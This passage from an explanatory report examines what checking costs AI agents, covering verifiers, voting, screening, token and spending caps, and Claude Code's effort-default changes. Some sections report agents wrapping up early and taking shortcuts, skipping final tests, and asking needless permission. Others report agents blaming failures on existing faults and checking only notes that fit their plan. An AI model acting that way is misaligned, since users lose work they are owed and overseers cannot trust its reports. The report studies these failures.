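A harmful flip occurs when a check turns a right answer into a wrong one. The change in accuracy from checking is the share of answers it fixes minus the share it flips, so accuracy can rise even when there are many harmful flips. On MATH500, checking everything fixed 18.7% of answers and flipped 2.2%. Selective checking fixed nearly as many, 18.3%, and flipped only 1.0%. On CommonsenseQA, checking everything fixed only 1.8% and flipped 5.9%, so it used extra tokens and lowered accuracy.

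A verifier that chooses among several answers can also flip a correct result to a wrong one. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested a trained verifier on GSM8K problems where the majority answer was already right. Voting chose correctly 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, the same approach reduced selection errors from 24.7% to 3.1%. Nearly all of that gain came from problems where the majority was wrong, since voting already chose correctly 99.1% of the time when the majority was right.

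*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when a check should overturn a vote. Suppose three out of four attempts agree on one answer and the fourth gives another. Suppose also that answers with three votes are right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and answers with one vote are right 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9). To prefer the minority answer, the system needs evidence more than 4 ÷ (1/9) = 36 times as likely to appear for a right answer as for a wrong one. A checker that approves 90% of right answers would therefore have to approve fewer than 2.5% of wrong ones. The models described earlier that reviewed medical images approved 71% of wrong answers.

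Agrawal and colleagues then tested a system designed to avoid flips. If four attempts agree, the system returns their answer without a check. If they disagree, a checker compares the different answers in a single call that leaves out the vote counts. The system keeps the majority answer unless the checker rejects it and accepts a different one.

When a stronger model checked the answers, accuracy rose by 5.0 points on GSM8K, 5.9 on MATH-500 and 3.5 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Across 2,918 problems, the stronger model corrected 148 wrong answers and made 4 correct ones wrong. When the original model checked its own attempts with the same prompt and rules, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.3 points. It approved its own solutions about ten times as often as the stronger model did.

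On the three tests, the stronger checker added 44%, 83% and 100% to the tokens used for the four attempts. It scored 0.6 to 9.2 points higher when it could reason freely than when it had to fill in a detailed form quoting the problem and listing each condition.

A stronger model that is available to check answers could instead answer the question itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examined this choice for questions about videos. In some settings, the verifier was more accurate when it solved the problem directly, and it cost less because it didn't have to read the candidate answers. Where voting was already close to the best possible result, verification did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy. Verification was worthwhile only when voting left room for improvement and the verifier was clearly stronger and came from a different model family.

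### Screening candidates before an expensive check

When a check is expensive, a cheap score can decide which candidates deserve it. Dughmi and colleagues derived the threshold for this decision, mentioned earlier. Let *g* be the cost of producing and scoring a candidate, *v* the cost of verifying it, and *h* its chance of passing, given its score. The best threshold τ satisfies

*v* × (average of *h* − τ, counting negative values as zero) = τ × *g*,

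and the expected cost of finding a correct answer is *v*/τ.

Suppose generating a candidate costs $1 and verifying it costs $10. One candidate in five gets a high score and has a 50% chance of being right, while the rest have a 5% chance. The equation becomes 10 × 0.2 × (0.5 − τ) = τ, so τ is one third. The system should verify only the high scorers, since only their chance of being right exceeds τ. Finding one high scorer takes five candidates on average, so generating them and verifying the high scorer costs $15. Half of the high scorers pass, which brings the average cost per correct answer to $30. Verifying every candidate would cost about $79 per correct answer.

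In practice, these probabilities are unknown. Dughmi and colleagues' adaptive policy therefore starts with a small budget and roughly doubles it each round, producing more candidates and verifying those with the highest scores until one passes. This policy always succeeded on the solvable problems, while the best fixed policy with the same average budget succeeded in 74.4% of trials in mathematics and 88.0% in programming.

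This method assumes that the final verifier is always right. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *CoBa*, screened candidates for a verifier that can make mistakes:

1. The system draws two answers.
2. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, scores each one.
3. If at least 60% of the answers agree and the score is at least 0.7, the system stops drawing. Otherwise, it draws and scores another answer, up to a maximum of eight.
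4. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, verifies up to four of the best candidates.
5. The system chooses an answer by combining both models' scores with how common each answer was.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on mathematics and logic problems. In the table, cost is the number of tokens multiplied by the size of the model that processed them, relative to a single answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
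| Single answer | 75.7% | 1.0 |
| Early stopping | 83.5% | 3.5 |
| Screening, up to 4 answers and 2 verified | 82.9% | 4.2 |
| Screening, up to 8 answers and 4 verified | 85.1% | 6.7 |
| Vote over 8 answers | 84.5% | 8.1 |
| Evaluating candidates broadly | 85.2% | 13.1 |
| Vote over 16 answers | 85.1% | 16.2 |

The larger screening system was as accurate as a vote over 16 answers and cost 59% less. But a vote over 8 answers cost only about a fifth more than the screening system, and the difference in accuracy was not significant. An early-stopping rule that averaged fewer than three model calls was more accurate than the smaller screening system and cost less. At moderate budgets, then, deciding when to stop drawing answers helped more than verifying them.

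### Screening complete coding runs

Screening can save far more when each candidate is a complete coding run. Some open coding agents produce 16 runs for each task, and a verifier model reads them all and keeps the eight it scores highest. Existing and newly written tests then narrow these down, and the verifier's original scores decide among the rest. For one such agent, DeepSWE-Preview, the verifier used about 51,700 tokens per run, or 827,000 per task. The agent used only slightly more to produce the runs, so λ, in Singhi and colleagues' terms, was about 1. With test writing included, checking the runs used more tokens than producing them.

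*LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the verifier's first pass with a filter that uses no extra tokens. When a model reads or writes text, it computes internal values called hidden states, which a system can save. The filter compares the hidden states from each run with those from 1,383 successful and 1,383 unsuccessful training runs. It does this separately for the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the results it received, and gives later steps more weight. A run gets a high score only if it resembles successful runs more than unsuccessful ones on all three. The filter then averages this score with one from a small trained classifier.

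The filter keeps 8 of the 16 runs. Existing and newly written tests cut these to about four, which the verifier then reads at about 46,200 tokens each. The table shows the average per task on SWE-bench Verified.

| | Verifier reads all 16 | LatentSift |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier tokens | 827,000 | 181,000 |
| Tokens for writing tests | 208,000 | 211,000 |
| Total for checking | 1,035,000 | 392,000 |
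| Tasks solved | 59.3% | 60.1% |

Total checking tokens fell by 62% for this agent and by about half for two others. The gain is only about four more tasks solved out of 500, so the result is better read as equal accuracy for less money. For one of the other agents, R2EGym, a different verifier that read all 16 runs reached 49.7% of tasks solved, compared with 47.7% for LatentSift, but used about twice as many tokens.

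A simpler filter may achieve much of the saving. When at least one of the 16 runs was correct, LatentSift kept a correct one 97.7% of the time, while choosing eight at random did so 93.2% of the time. For R2EGym, keeping the runs with the fewest steps led to 47.6% of tasks being solved, almost the same as with LatentSift. These simple rules also work with closed models, whose hidden states customers can't see.

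Writing tests now accounts for the largest share of the remaining token use. Each time the workflow reaches that stage, it uses about 244,000 tokens to write one set of tests, which it then runs on every remaining candidate. Writing the set takes the same number of tokens whether there are two candidates or eight, so better screening saves tokens here only if the system skips the stage.

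## Token limits and spending caps

In the experiments on fixed budgets, researchers decided in advance how much of the budget would go to checking. Most agent runs have only an overall limit on rounds, tokens, money or time. The agent works until it finishes or reaches that limit, and checking gets whatever is left.

### Why a limit reaches the checks first

A run that ends early loses its final checks first. In Bai and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used about 26% of its rounds for validation and closeout. If all of those rounds came at the end, a limit set a quarter below what the run needed would leave a repair that looked complete but had no final test.

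How much of its budget an agent must reserve for checking depends on what the limit counts. In the earlier example, a run lasts 40 rounds and each round adds 2,500 tokens. Keeping the last ten rounds for checking takes 25% of the budget if the limit counts rounds. It takes about 44% if the limit counts re-read history, because those ten rounds account for about 860,000 of the 1.95 million tokens re-read during the run.

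Agents tend to underestimate their own token use, so the harness usually has to reserve part of the budget for checking. In *OPAL* (2026), where agents rework libraries of computer-checked proofs, the harness sends one warning after 80% of the allowed turns, asking the agent to get its work to compile. This protects only a minimal check, that the work compiles. A full measurement of the result takes 10 to 20 minutes, too long to repeat after every edit.

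The harness in *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) has a critic that reviews the agent's progress, and the agent loses any work it hasn't submitted by round 150. After round 100, the harness therefore instructs the critic to prioritize recommending submission if the agent's changes address the issue. This is sensible given the cutoff, but it means the critic puts submission ahead of finding faults for the last third of the run.

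### Limits on tokens and money

The best evidence on token caps comes from *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026), in which an open-weight model tried to fix 136 faulty Python functions, in four runs each. After each attempt, the harness ran hidden tests and reported how many had passed, and the model could try again. The model succeeded in 73.5% of runs without a cap and in 53.5% with a cap worth about two attempts. On a second set of tasks, its success rate rose from 63.0% with a cap worth one attempt to 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four.

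These caps mainly prevented retries after a failed test, so the experiment comes close to measuring how a limit affects the cycle of testing and repair. The harness also ended the run without testing the answer if the answer exceeded the cap.

The cap also reduced the tokens used per successful repair from 13,720 to 1,179, mostly by cutting short runs that would have failed anyway. Of the 144 uncapped runs that failed, 136 continued until they hit a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens. Removing the cap produced 109 more successful repairs and used about 47,000 extra tokens for each, including the tokens used in failed runs. Even if every extra token were billed at Qwen3.7-Max's output price, an additional repair would cost only about $0.25. In professional work, the cap would probably lose more than it saved.

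The same budget also buys very different amounts of work from different models. In *SeVerus* (2026), agents had $5 per attempt to prove that Rust programs were correct. The model Sol mostly ran out of money, while Luna, whose input tokens cost about 18 times less, often stopped early without a good reason. On the 44 problems where an attempt by Sol had run out of budget, Luna spent a median of 79 minutes and $0.73. It solved 16 of them, including 6 that no attempt by Sol had solved. When a task has a reliable checker, a cheaper model that can afford to keep trying may therefore do better than a stronger one that runs out of money.

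Some harnesses intervene before the budget runs out. TokenOps, a cost-control system from Microsoft, switches the agent to a cheaper model when about 80% of the budget is spent and instructs it to "answer from what you have". It blocks further calls once the budget is gone. In a test with 27 runs, the average cost fell by 78.9%, from $0.068 to $0.014, and the share of runs that finished within the cap rose from 67% to 96%.

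Neither figure measures whether the answers were right, and Microsoft acknowledges that a cost cap can't detect wrong answers. The instruction at 80% discourages further checking, and any check the agent still runs will use a weaker model. In TokenOps, agents that work in sequence also share one budget, and the system halts the run if the next agent's call might exceed what remains. A critic that reviewed the finished work would run last, so the agents before it could use up the budget it needs.

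AWS's *AGENTCOST01-BP01 Use the reflection pattern to design efficient agent reasoning loops* also recommends limiting rounds and tokens for every agent, with full self-correction only when the first output scores below a threshold on a cheap check. It lists correcting every output as a mistake and recommends turning self-correction off for types of task that never benefit from it. This advice mostly agrees with the break-even rule, but a team following it could wrongly turn off a check that saves more than it costs by catching rare, expensive errors.

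### Limits on rounds and running time

A limit on tool calls can greatly reduce the number of tasks a coding agent solves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, ran Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified with different limits. It solved 36.8% of tasks with 50 calls, 53.2% with 60 and 63.0% with 70. With the 50-call limit it used 46 calls on average, so many runs must have reached the limit or come close to it. These figures don't separate runs that never found a repair from those that found one but ran out of calls before testing or submitting it.

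Some of the work a limit cuts off may be unnecessary. According to *Termination Lag* (2026), coding agents often solve the problem early but keep working, and further edits can undo a correct repair. When a run exceeds its budget, the coding harness SWE-agent automatically submits whatever edits exist. This saves early solutions but also submits unfinished work without a final check.

The closest measurements of how limits affect testing come from tasks where the agent's job is to write tests. Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, had agents write the parts of a test that imitate an outside service, such as a bank's payment system, and check that the program uses it correctly. With a 60-second limit, 10.5% of the Java tests and 5.5% of the Python tests worked, compared with 92.4% and 91.4% with a 600-second limit. Under the shorter limit, the agents had too little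 time to run their tests and fix the ones that failed.

However, more time did not make the tests more faithful to the behavior they were supposed to check. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) found something similar with a limit on steps. Its agents had to turn a written specification into a set of automatic checks. When the limit rose from 30 steps to 50, two agents based on open-weight models delivered something in 95% of tasks, up from 68% and 77%. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol did not depend on the limit, and Claude Opus 5's checks became hardly any more faithful to the specification. No agent produced checks that were both faithful and thorough in more than 63% of tasks, mainly because some checks demanded things the specification did not require and others copied the existing program's behavior. Raising a tight limit can help an agent deliver a working test, but it won't correct the agent's misunderstanding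 of what to test.

### The context window and "context anxiety"

The context window is the amount of text a model can process at once, including the answer it is writing. It is a million tokens in most current Claude models and 200,000 in some older ones. If the model reaches the limit while writing, its answer stops. Harnesses avoid this by compacting the conversation history.

Some models change their behavior before they reach the limit. Anthropic's Rajasekaran uses the term "context anxiety" for a model's tendency to wrap up its work too early as it nears what it believes is its context limit. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tendency was so strong that compaction did not solve it. The harness had to clear the context and start a new agent with written notes from the previous one, which added tokens and delay.

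Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had similar trouble when it rebuilt Devin for Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Kellogg (2025) noted at the time, in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, that the model summarized its work aggressively near the end of its context. A later account by fischerafael, *The model that learned to worry*, adds that the model took shortcuts and consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. Such an agent could skip its final checks even when it has plenty of tokens left for them. Cognition addressed this by enabling a million-token context window, which presumably made the limit seem further away.

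Later models seem to have much less of this problem. Rajasekaran found that Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behavior, so he dropped the context resets, and Opus 4.6 later worked coherently on one application for more than two hours. Better training may explain this, but so may differences in the information the models receive. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 get an automatic update on their remaining context after each tool call. The evidence for improvement comes from one engineer's experience with two models, without a controlled comparison, and doesn't cover models released since.

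### Agents that know their budget

A model that stops too early may have misjudged its limit. Liu and colleagues studied a different problem, in which agents leave most of their budget unused. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro difficult research questions from the BrowseComp benchmark. The model made about 14 searches per question whether its limit was 30 or 100, and stopped when it found a plausible answer or got stuck.

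Their remedy was a short status message after every tool result, giving the number of calls used and remaining for each tool. It counts calls because a sensible token budget is hard to set in advance. The agent also gets instructions for four levels of remaining budget:

- With at least 70% left, it explores broadly.
- Between 30% and 70%, it fills the main gaps in what it knows.
- Between 10% and 30%, it makes one focused search, either to "verify a single critical fact" or to finish.
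- Below 10%, it makes only essential calls, and gives no answer if it is still uncertain and can't search further.

The table shows the share of tasks completed correctly with and without the messages. For BrowseComp, the limit applies separately to searches and page visits.

| Task | Limit on tool calls | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 10 | 10.3% | 12.8% |
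| Web research (BrowseComp) | 100 | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Customer support | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer support | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

In coding, the gain was much larger under the tighter limit, and the agents used almost the same number of calls with and without the messages. The gain most likely came from agents finishing in time more often. The coding experiment didn't measure how much the agents checked their work, so the messages may have helped them run their final tests or led them to skip those tests.

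For web research, Liu and colleagues also built a larger system with a separate verification step. When the agent proposes an answer, a verifier goes through every condition in the question and marks it as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify. It then chooses one of three actions:

- It accepts the answer if every condition is satisfied.
- It continues with the same approach if only a few conditions remain unverified, the approach is sound, and there is enough budget to correct the answer.
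- It changes course if the approach is a dead end, if searches have failed repeatedly, or if the remaining budget is too small to rescue the current approach.

If the verifier rejects an answer, it summarizes what went wrong so the next attempt doesn't repeat the same searches. Even after accepting an answer, the system makes new attempts until it has used up a tool's budget. A model then picks the best of the accepted answers.

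A version of the system that stopped at the first accepted answer got 18.7% of BrowseComp questions right, and 15.4% without the verification step. On two other benchmarks, verification added only 1.0 and 1.4 points. The full system got 24.6% of BrowseComp questions right, nearly twice the simple agent's 12.6% under the same limit. But it used far more of that limit, with 87 searches instead of 14, and cost about $1.10 per question instead of $0.10. Verification accounted for only about an eighth of its tokens, so most of the extra money went to further attempts.

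Nabi and colleagues found no benefit from telling an agent its budget. Under the cap worth two attempts, their model succeeded in 57.9% of runs when the prompt stated the cap and in 60.7% when it contained an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead. A running countdown made no difference either. Adding the irrelevant sentence raised success by 7.2 points over adding nothing. Liu and colleagues had no such control, so part of their gain may have come simply from having more text in the prompt.

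That effect probably can't explain a gain of 18.6 points in coding. The two results more likely differ because of how much the agents could decide. Nabi and colleagues' harness tested every attempt automatically, so their model didn't need to save any of its budget for a final check or make a submission in time. Liu and colleagues' agents had to choose when to search, test and stop. They also had a count of tool calls, which may be easier to plan around than tokens.

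Even an agent that reserves budget for checks may check the wrong things. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) examines agents that inherit notes, some out of date, from earlier work and can verify only a few. It cites an earlier experiment in which agents mostly verified notes that supported the plan they already had. When a note stated a constraint relevant to their decision, they were much less likely to verify it than when the same note omitted the constraint. One remedy is for the harness to make the agent first inspect the notes its decision depends on, instead of letting it choose which notes to check.

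Budget-aware agents could also free money for checks by ending runs they expect to fail. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) found that models usually recognized failure only in the last fifth of a failed run. Stopping a run as soon as the model predicted failure still saved 28 to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, but it lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

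### What current products tell the model

Developers can turn on a feature that shows most current Claude models a budget. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a running countdown that covers everything the model does in response to one user message, including its thinking and the tool results it reads. The feature is in beta, supports models up to Claude Fable 5.2, and doesn't work in Claude Code.

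The countdown includes only new text. The budget doesn't shrink when the harness re-sends the history, although the customer pays for the model to read it again. The last ten of forty rounds would therefore use about a quarter of a task budget, compared with 44% under a limit that counted re-reading. This makes it easier to leave room for a late check, but the countdown is a poor measure of what the task costs the customer.

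Anthropic intends the countdown to help the model "finish gracefully", for example by summarizing its findings and reporting its progress. An honest progress report is better than work that breaks off, but it doesn't test the work. The model also thinks less as the budget runs down, so it may think least during its final check. To avoid restricting ordinary tasks, Anthropic suggests starting with a budget that 99% of them already stay within. The model can exceed this advisory budget, so developers who need a hard limit must set one separately.

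### Company spending caps

Many employers began limiting AI use in 2026, after some had encouraged employees to use as much as possible. Amazon had ranked staff by how many tokens they used, but it dropped the leaderboard. In early June, Uber capped AI spending at $1,500 per employee per month, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). Accounts differ on whether the cap covers all of an employee's tools together or each one separately. The same month, *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AT&T had begun limiting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and that Meta was reining in staff spending on AI tools.

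Citi reportedly switched off more expensive models in June, and in October Apple reportedly cut some engineers' daily spending limit from $300 to $200. Unlike a spending cap, removing a model still lets employees run as many checks as before, but with weaker models.

The heaviest business users of AI spend far more, averaging about $7,500 per employee per month. Landymore mentions one person who used more than $150,000 of tokens in a month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The table converts the daily figures to a month of 21 working days.

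| | Per person per month |
|---|---|
| Uber's cap | $1,500 |
| Apple's cap for some engineers | $4,200 |
| Average at the heaviest business users | $7,500 |
| OpenAI's median researcher | $50,400 |

The median researcher at OpenAI uses more than 30 times what Uber allows, though OpenAI pays less than list price because it runs its own models, and its researchers do different work from most of Uber's employees. At OpenAI's level of use, a team could have several agents review every change, but under Uber's limit it would have to choose which changes get that much review.

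Even Uber's cap allows many small checks. It comes to about $71 per working day, enough for more than 700 of the late checks by GPT-6.2 Astra priced earlier at $0.096 each. Large checks would use it up much faster, since the whole month's allowance would pay for only 75 reviews at $20 each, or seven runs of the $200 harness that built the game-making program.

A monthly cap could also change how people check work as their allowance runs low. Someone who has used most of it by the 25th might skip an expensive review, switch to a cheaper model or test the work by hand. The reports on these companies don't measure what happened to testing or review after the caps, so this link is inferred from experiments on single runs. Employees might instead cut waste first, such as agents rereading the same code, so a modest cut in spending need not reduce useful checks.

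## Response-time targets and default effort settings

A user with plenty of budget left may still not want to wait for another check. More money buys more tokens, but an agent still writes its answer one token at a time and often can't start a check until the previous step has finished. How much delay is acceptable depends on what the user is doing while the agent works.

### What waiting costs

The break-even rule can treat delay as another cost. If a check takes *t* seconds and each second of waiting costs the user *w*, the check is worth running when

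*p* × *d* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *f* + *w* × *t*.

Suppose the late check by Qwen3.7-Max takes 30 seconds. The model takes ten seconds to write 1,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second, and the tests take twenty seconds to run. A developer on $72 an hour who waits for the check loses $0.60 of working time, while the tokens cost $0.045. In the earlier example, the check paid for itself if an escaped error cost more than $1.20. Including the wait raises that threshold to about $7.90. If the developer works on something else in the meantime, *w* is close to zero and the threshold falls back to about $1.20.

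This also gives a rough test for when to pay for faster inference. OpenAI's Ultrafast service would add about $0.19 to the GPT-6.2 Astra check priced earlier, so it is worth buying if it saves more than ten seconds of a developer's attention. However, it speeds up only the model, so a five-minute test suite would take just as long to run.

The harm from waiting tends to rise in jumps rather than steadily. A caller may hang up after a few seconds of silence, and a developer who has moved on to another task while waiting needs time to get back into the first one.

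### Checks in sequence and in parallel

The delays from checks add up when they run one after another, but when they run at the same time, the user waits only for the slowest. If four critics need 30 seconds each and the agent needs a minute to repair whatever they find, running the critics in sequence with a repair after each takes six minutes. Running them simultaneously, followed by a single repair, takes a minute and a half.

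The saving shrinks if the critics' running times vary, because with four critics it is more likely that at least one will be slow. If the times follow an exponential distribution, in which a few reviews run very long, the slowest of four takes on average 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 times the mean review time. The wait is then about two minutes, still a third of the time four rounds would take.

Running critics in parallel doesn't make them cheaper, as Zhang and colleagues' results showed, but it lets a harness with a tight time limit and a generous budget get several reviews. Because simultaneous critics all see the same version of the work, none of them can check the repair, which requires another round of review and adds to the wait.

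A harness can also deliver the work first and check it afterwards. A pull request reviewer works this way, since the developer can do something else until the comments arrive. This is safe only if the user can still undo the result, so it suits a proposed code change better than a refund or a sent email.

### How long different users can wait

Live voice agents have the least time to check their work. People in conversation usually reply within a fraction of a second, but an agent that wrote 1,000 tokens of checking before it spoke would be silent for ten seconds at the speed assumed above. It can still apply quick fixed rules, such as comparing a refund with a limit, but it has no time for a critic. With some models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, developers can turn off thinking before the first response and keep it between tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and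 thinking settings*, the total response time is then the same or shorter.

In interactive coding, users will wait seconds or perhaps a few minutes for a response, provided they can see something happening. In the comparison of security reviewers described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 took 1.4 minutes per review, which a developer might wait for. GLM 5.3 took 20.8 minutes, which is very likely too long.

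Background work can take far longer. OpenAI charges less for requests that can wait for hours, and some developers leave coding agents running alone for half an hour or more. Claude Code can run many subagents in the background on one task, and Anthropic (2026) recommends this for work such as research that needs cross-checking.

The same person may move between these settings in an afternoon. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) encourages users to move toward background work by specifying the whole task at the start, reducing the number of exchanges, and having Claude play a sound when it finishes. It suggests low or medium effort for work that has to be fast, but warns that the model will be less capable on harder tasks at those levels.

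Background work also needs more checking than interactive work, because nobody is watching it. A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but may stay hidden in an automated pipeline until three tasks later.

### Claude Code's move to medium effort

Most users never make these trade-offs because the product comes with a default. Hallie describes the default effort level as the one that scales Claude's token use to what most people would want to spend on a task, and recommends it for most work. In her illustration, the same prompt uses about seven times as many tokens at high effort as at a lower level. Changing the default can therefore affect how much agents check their work in a very large number of runs.

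Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a change, which the company made in the spring of 2026 and reversed five weeks later. Claude Opus 4.6 arrived in Claude Code in February with high effort as the default. Some users then complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen, and that those sessions used a disproportionate number of tokens.

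In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency for the majority of tasks". It also avoided the occasional very long waits and made users' subscription limits last longer. On March 4, Anthropic made medium the default and explained the change in an in-product dialog.

Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added a startup notice and an effort selector to make the setting easier to see, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword that requests more thinking for one turn. Most users still stayed on medium effort. After more complaints, Anthropic restored high effort as the default on April 7 and called the earlier switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff". Users had said they would rather start with higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

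Most users kept medium, but this is weak evidence that they preferred it, because some hadn't noticed the new default. One developer wrote on Hacker News, a technology forum, that he learned of it only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day of work. Others may have been satisfied with medium for simple edits and had no reason to comment. Complaints came from people whose work suffered, so they can't be used to estimate how many users were better off with shorter waits.

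The internal tests may have been accurate but still misleading. An average score over many tasks can fall only slightly because most tasks need no extra checking and a few need a lot. If errors on those few tasks are especially serious, a small drop in the average can hurt users more than the time saved helps them.

### The caching bug and the word limits

Two other changes, meant to save tokens or time, followed while users were still complaining. Both reduced the quality of the work.

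The first concerned sessions left idle for more than an hour. By then the cache has expired, so the next message is charged at the full rate for the whole history. InfoQ reported an extreme example from Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, in which a user returning to a session with 900,000 tokens of history would use up a significant share of their allowance on one message. To make this cheaper, Anthropic decided to delete the model's old thinking once, when the user came back.

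A bug in the update, released on March 26, made the deletion repeat on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits and tool calls. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. An agent that can see what it changed but not why has trouble checking its own work.

The bug also made later requests miss the cache, because each deletion altered the history. Anthropic believes these misses explain separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

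The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, so engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on April 10. When Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

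The second change was an instruction to write less. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so from April 16 Claude Code's standing instructions limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and on one of them both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the limits. Anthropic removed the limits on April 20.

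Even a 3% drop can matter under the break-even rule. If it means three more failures in every 100 tasks, and each failure costs $20, the limits must save at least $0.60 per task to break even. That is 30 seconds of a developer's time, or more than the price of an attempt with a critic in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Models may also catch their mistakes in the text they write between tool calls. One user quoted by InfoQ argued that the instruction suppressed narration in which the model would have caught a mismatch with its source. This is plausible, but the evidence is one person's workaround.

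Anthropic says it will now test every change to these instructions on a broad set of evaluations for each model. It also plans a trial period and a gradual release for any change that might come at the expense of intelligence.

### What one developer's session logs show

The most detailed outside evidence comes from a complaint titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip maker AMD, filed it as issue 42796 in Claude Code's public repository on April 2, 2026. It drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The analysis, copied by benvanik (2026) in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from four software projects between January 30 and April 1.

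Its main measure is the number of files Claude read for each edit it made.

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% |

In the first period, Claude typically read the file it was about to change, along with related files and tests, and searched for other places that used the same code. Later it often made the edit without doing this research first. Some of the resulting mistakes were easy to recognize, such as new code inserted between a function and the comment that described it. A broader ratio of research to changes also fell, from 8.7 to 2.8, so Claude had not simply switched from reading files to searching them.

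The developer also had to interrupt Claude more often, from 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the first period to 5.9 in the third. A script that blocked Claude from stopping early, asking needless permission or blaming failures on existing faults was triggered 173 times in 17 days. The analysis reports zero times before March 8, but the developer apparently wrote the script only after the trouble began, so the comparison means little.

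These figures show less reading before edits, which is only one part of the checking an agent does. They don't measure whether the finished code was worse. User interruptions are closer to a measure of quality, though an annoyed user may also interrupt sooner.

The early data are thin, with edit counts that imply roughly 1,200 edits in the first period and 15,000 in the third. The analysis lists 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the model. A prompt normally needs at least one request, so the February logs are probably incomplete, and the analysis's most dramatic claim, an 80-fold rise in requests between February and March, is hard to accept. In early March the developer had also gone from running 1–3 sessions at once to running 5–10 or more, spread over ten projects. The ratio already varied a lot before any of the changes that Anthropic has described, falling from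 21.8 in the week of January 26 to 6.3 a week later.

Claude wrote the analysis from the developer's data and ended it with a plea to get back its "ability to think". The counts may still be right, since a program produced them from log files, but the interpretation deserves more caution. Claude attributed almost every change in the logs to shallower thinking.

### Cherny's replies

According to the analysis, most of the blame lay with a change that hid Claude's thinking from users in early March. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display, not how much the model thought. He added that hidden thinking would also be missing from the logs, and that this had probably influenced the results.

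That objection doesn't refute the main finding about thinking. The analysis estimated the length of hidden thinking from a signature attached to each block, which tracked the real length closely (a correlation of 0.97) in the 7,146 blocks where both were available. The largest fall also came while the text was still visible, with the median length dropping from about 2,200 characters in the first days of February to about 720 by the end of the month.

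Cherny offered two other explanations. The first was adaptive thinking, introduced with Opus 4.6 on February 9, in which the model sets how long it thinks at each step. The second was a default of medium effort, which he dated to March 3 and called "a sweet spot" between intelligence, delay and cost for most users. He recommended that people who wanted more thinking raise the setting, and said that Anthropic would test high effort as the default for Team and Enterprise customers. Shortly afterwards, the company made high effort the default again for everyone.

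A poster who said he had written the analysis replied in the same thread that his sessions had run at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off. If so, neither explanation fits his logs. He suspected that Anthropic was quietly reducing how much the model thought for subscribers when demand was high. Anthropic denies ever intentionally degrading its models and says the three changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the underlying service.

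The logs are weak evidence of rationing by demand. Estimated thinking was about 10% longer outside working hours before the thinking was hidden, which is consistent with rationing, but nearly 18% shorter outside those hours afterwards. The analysis instead cites the wide variation between hours, but the highest value, at one in the morning, is based on only 13 blocks.

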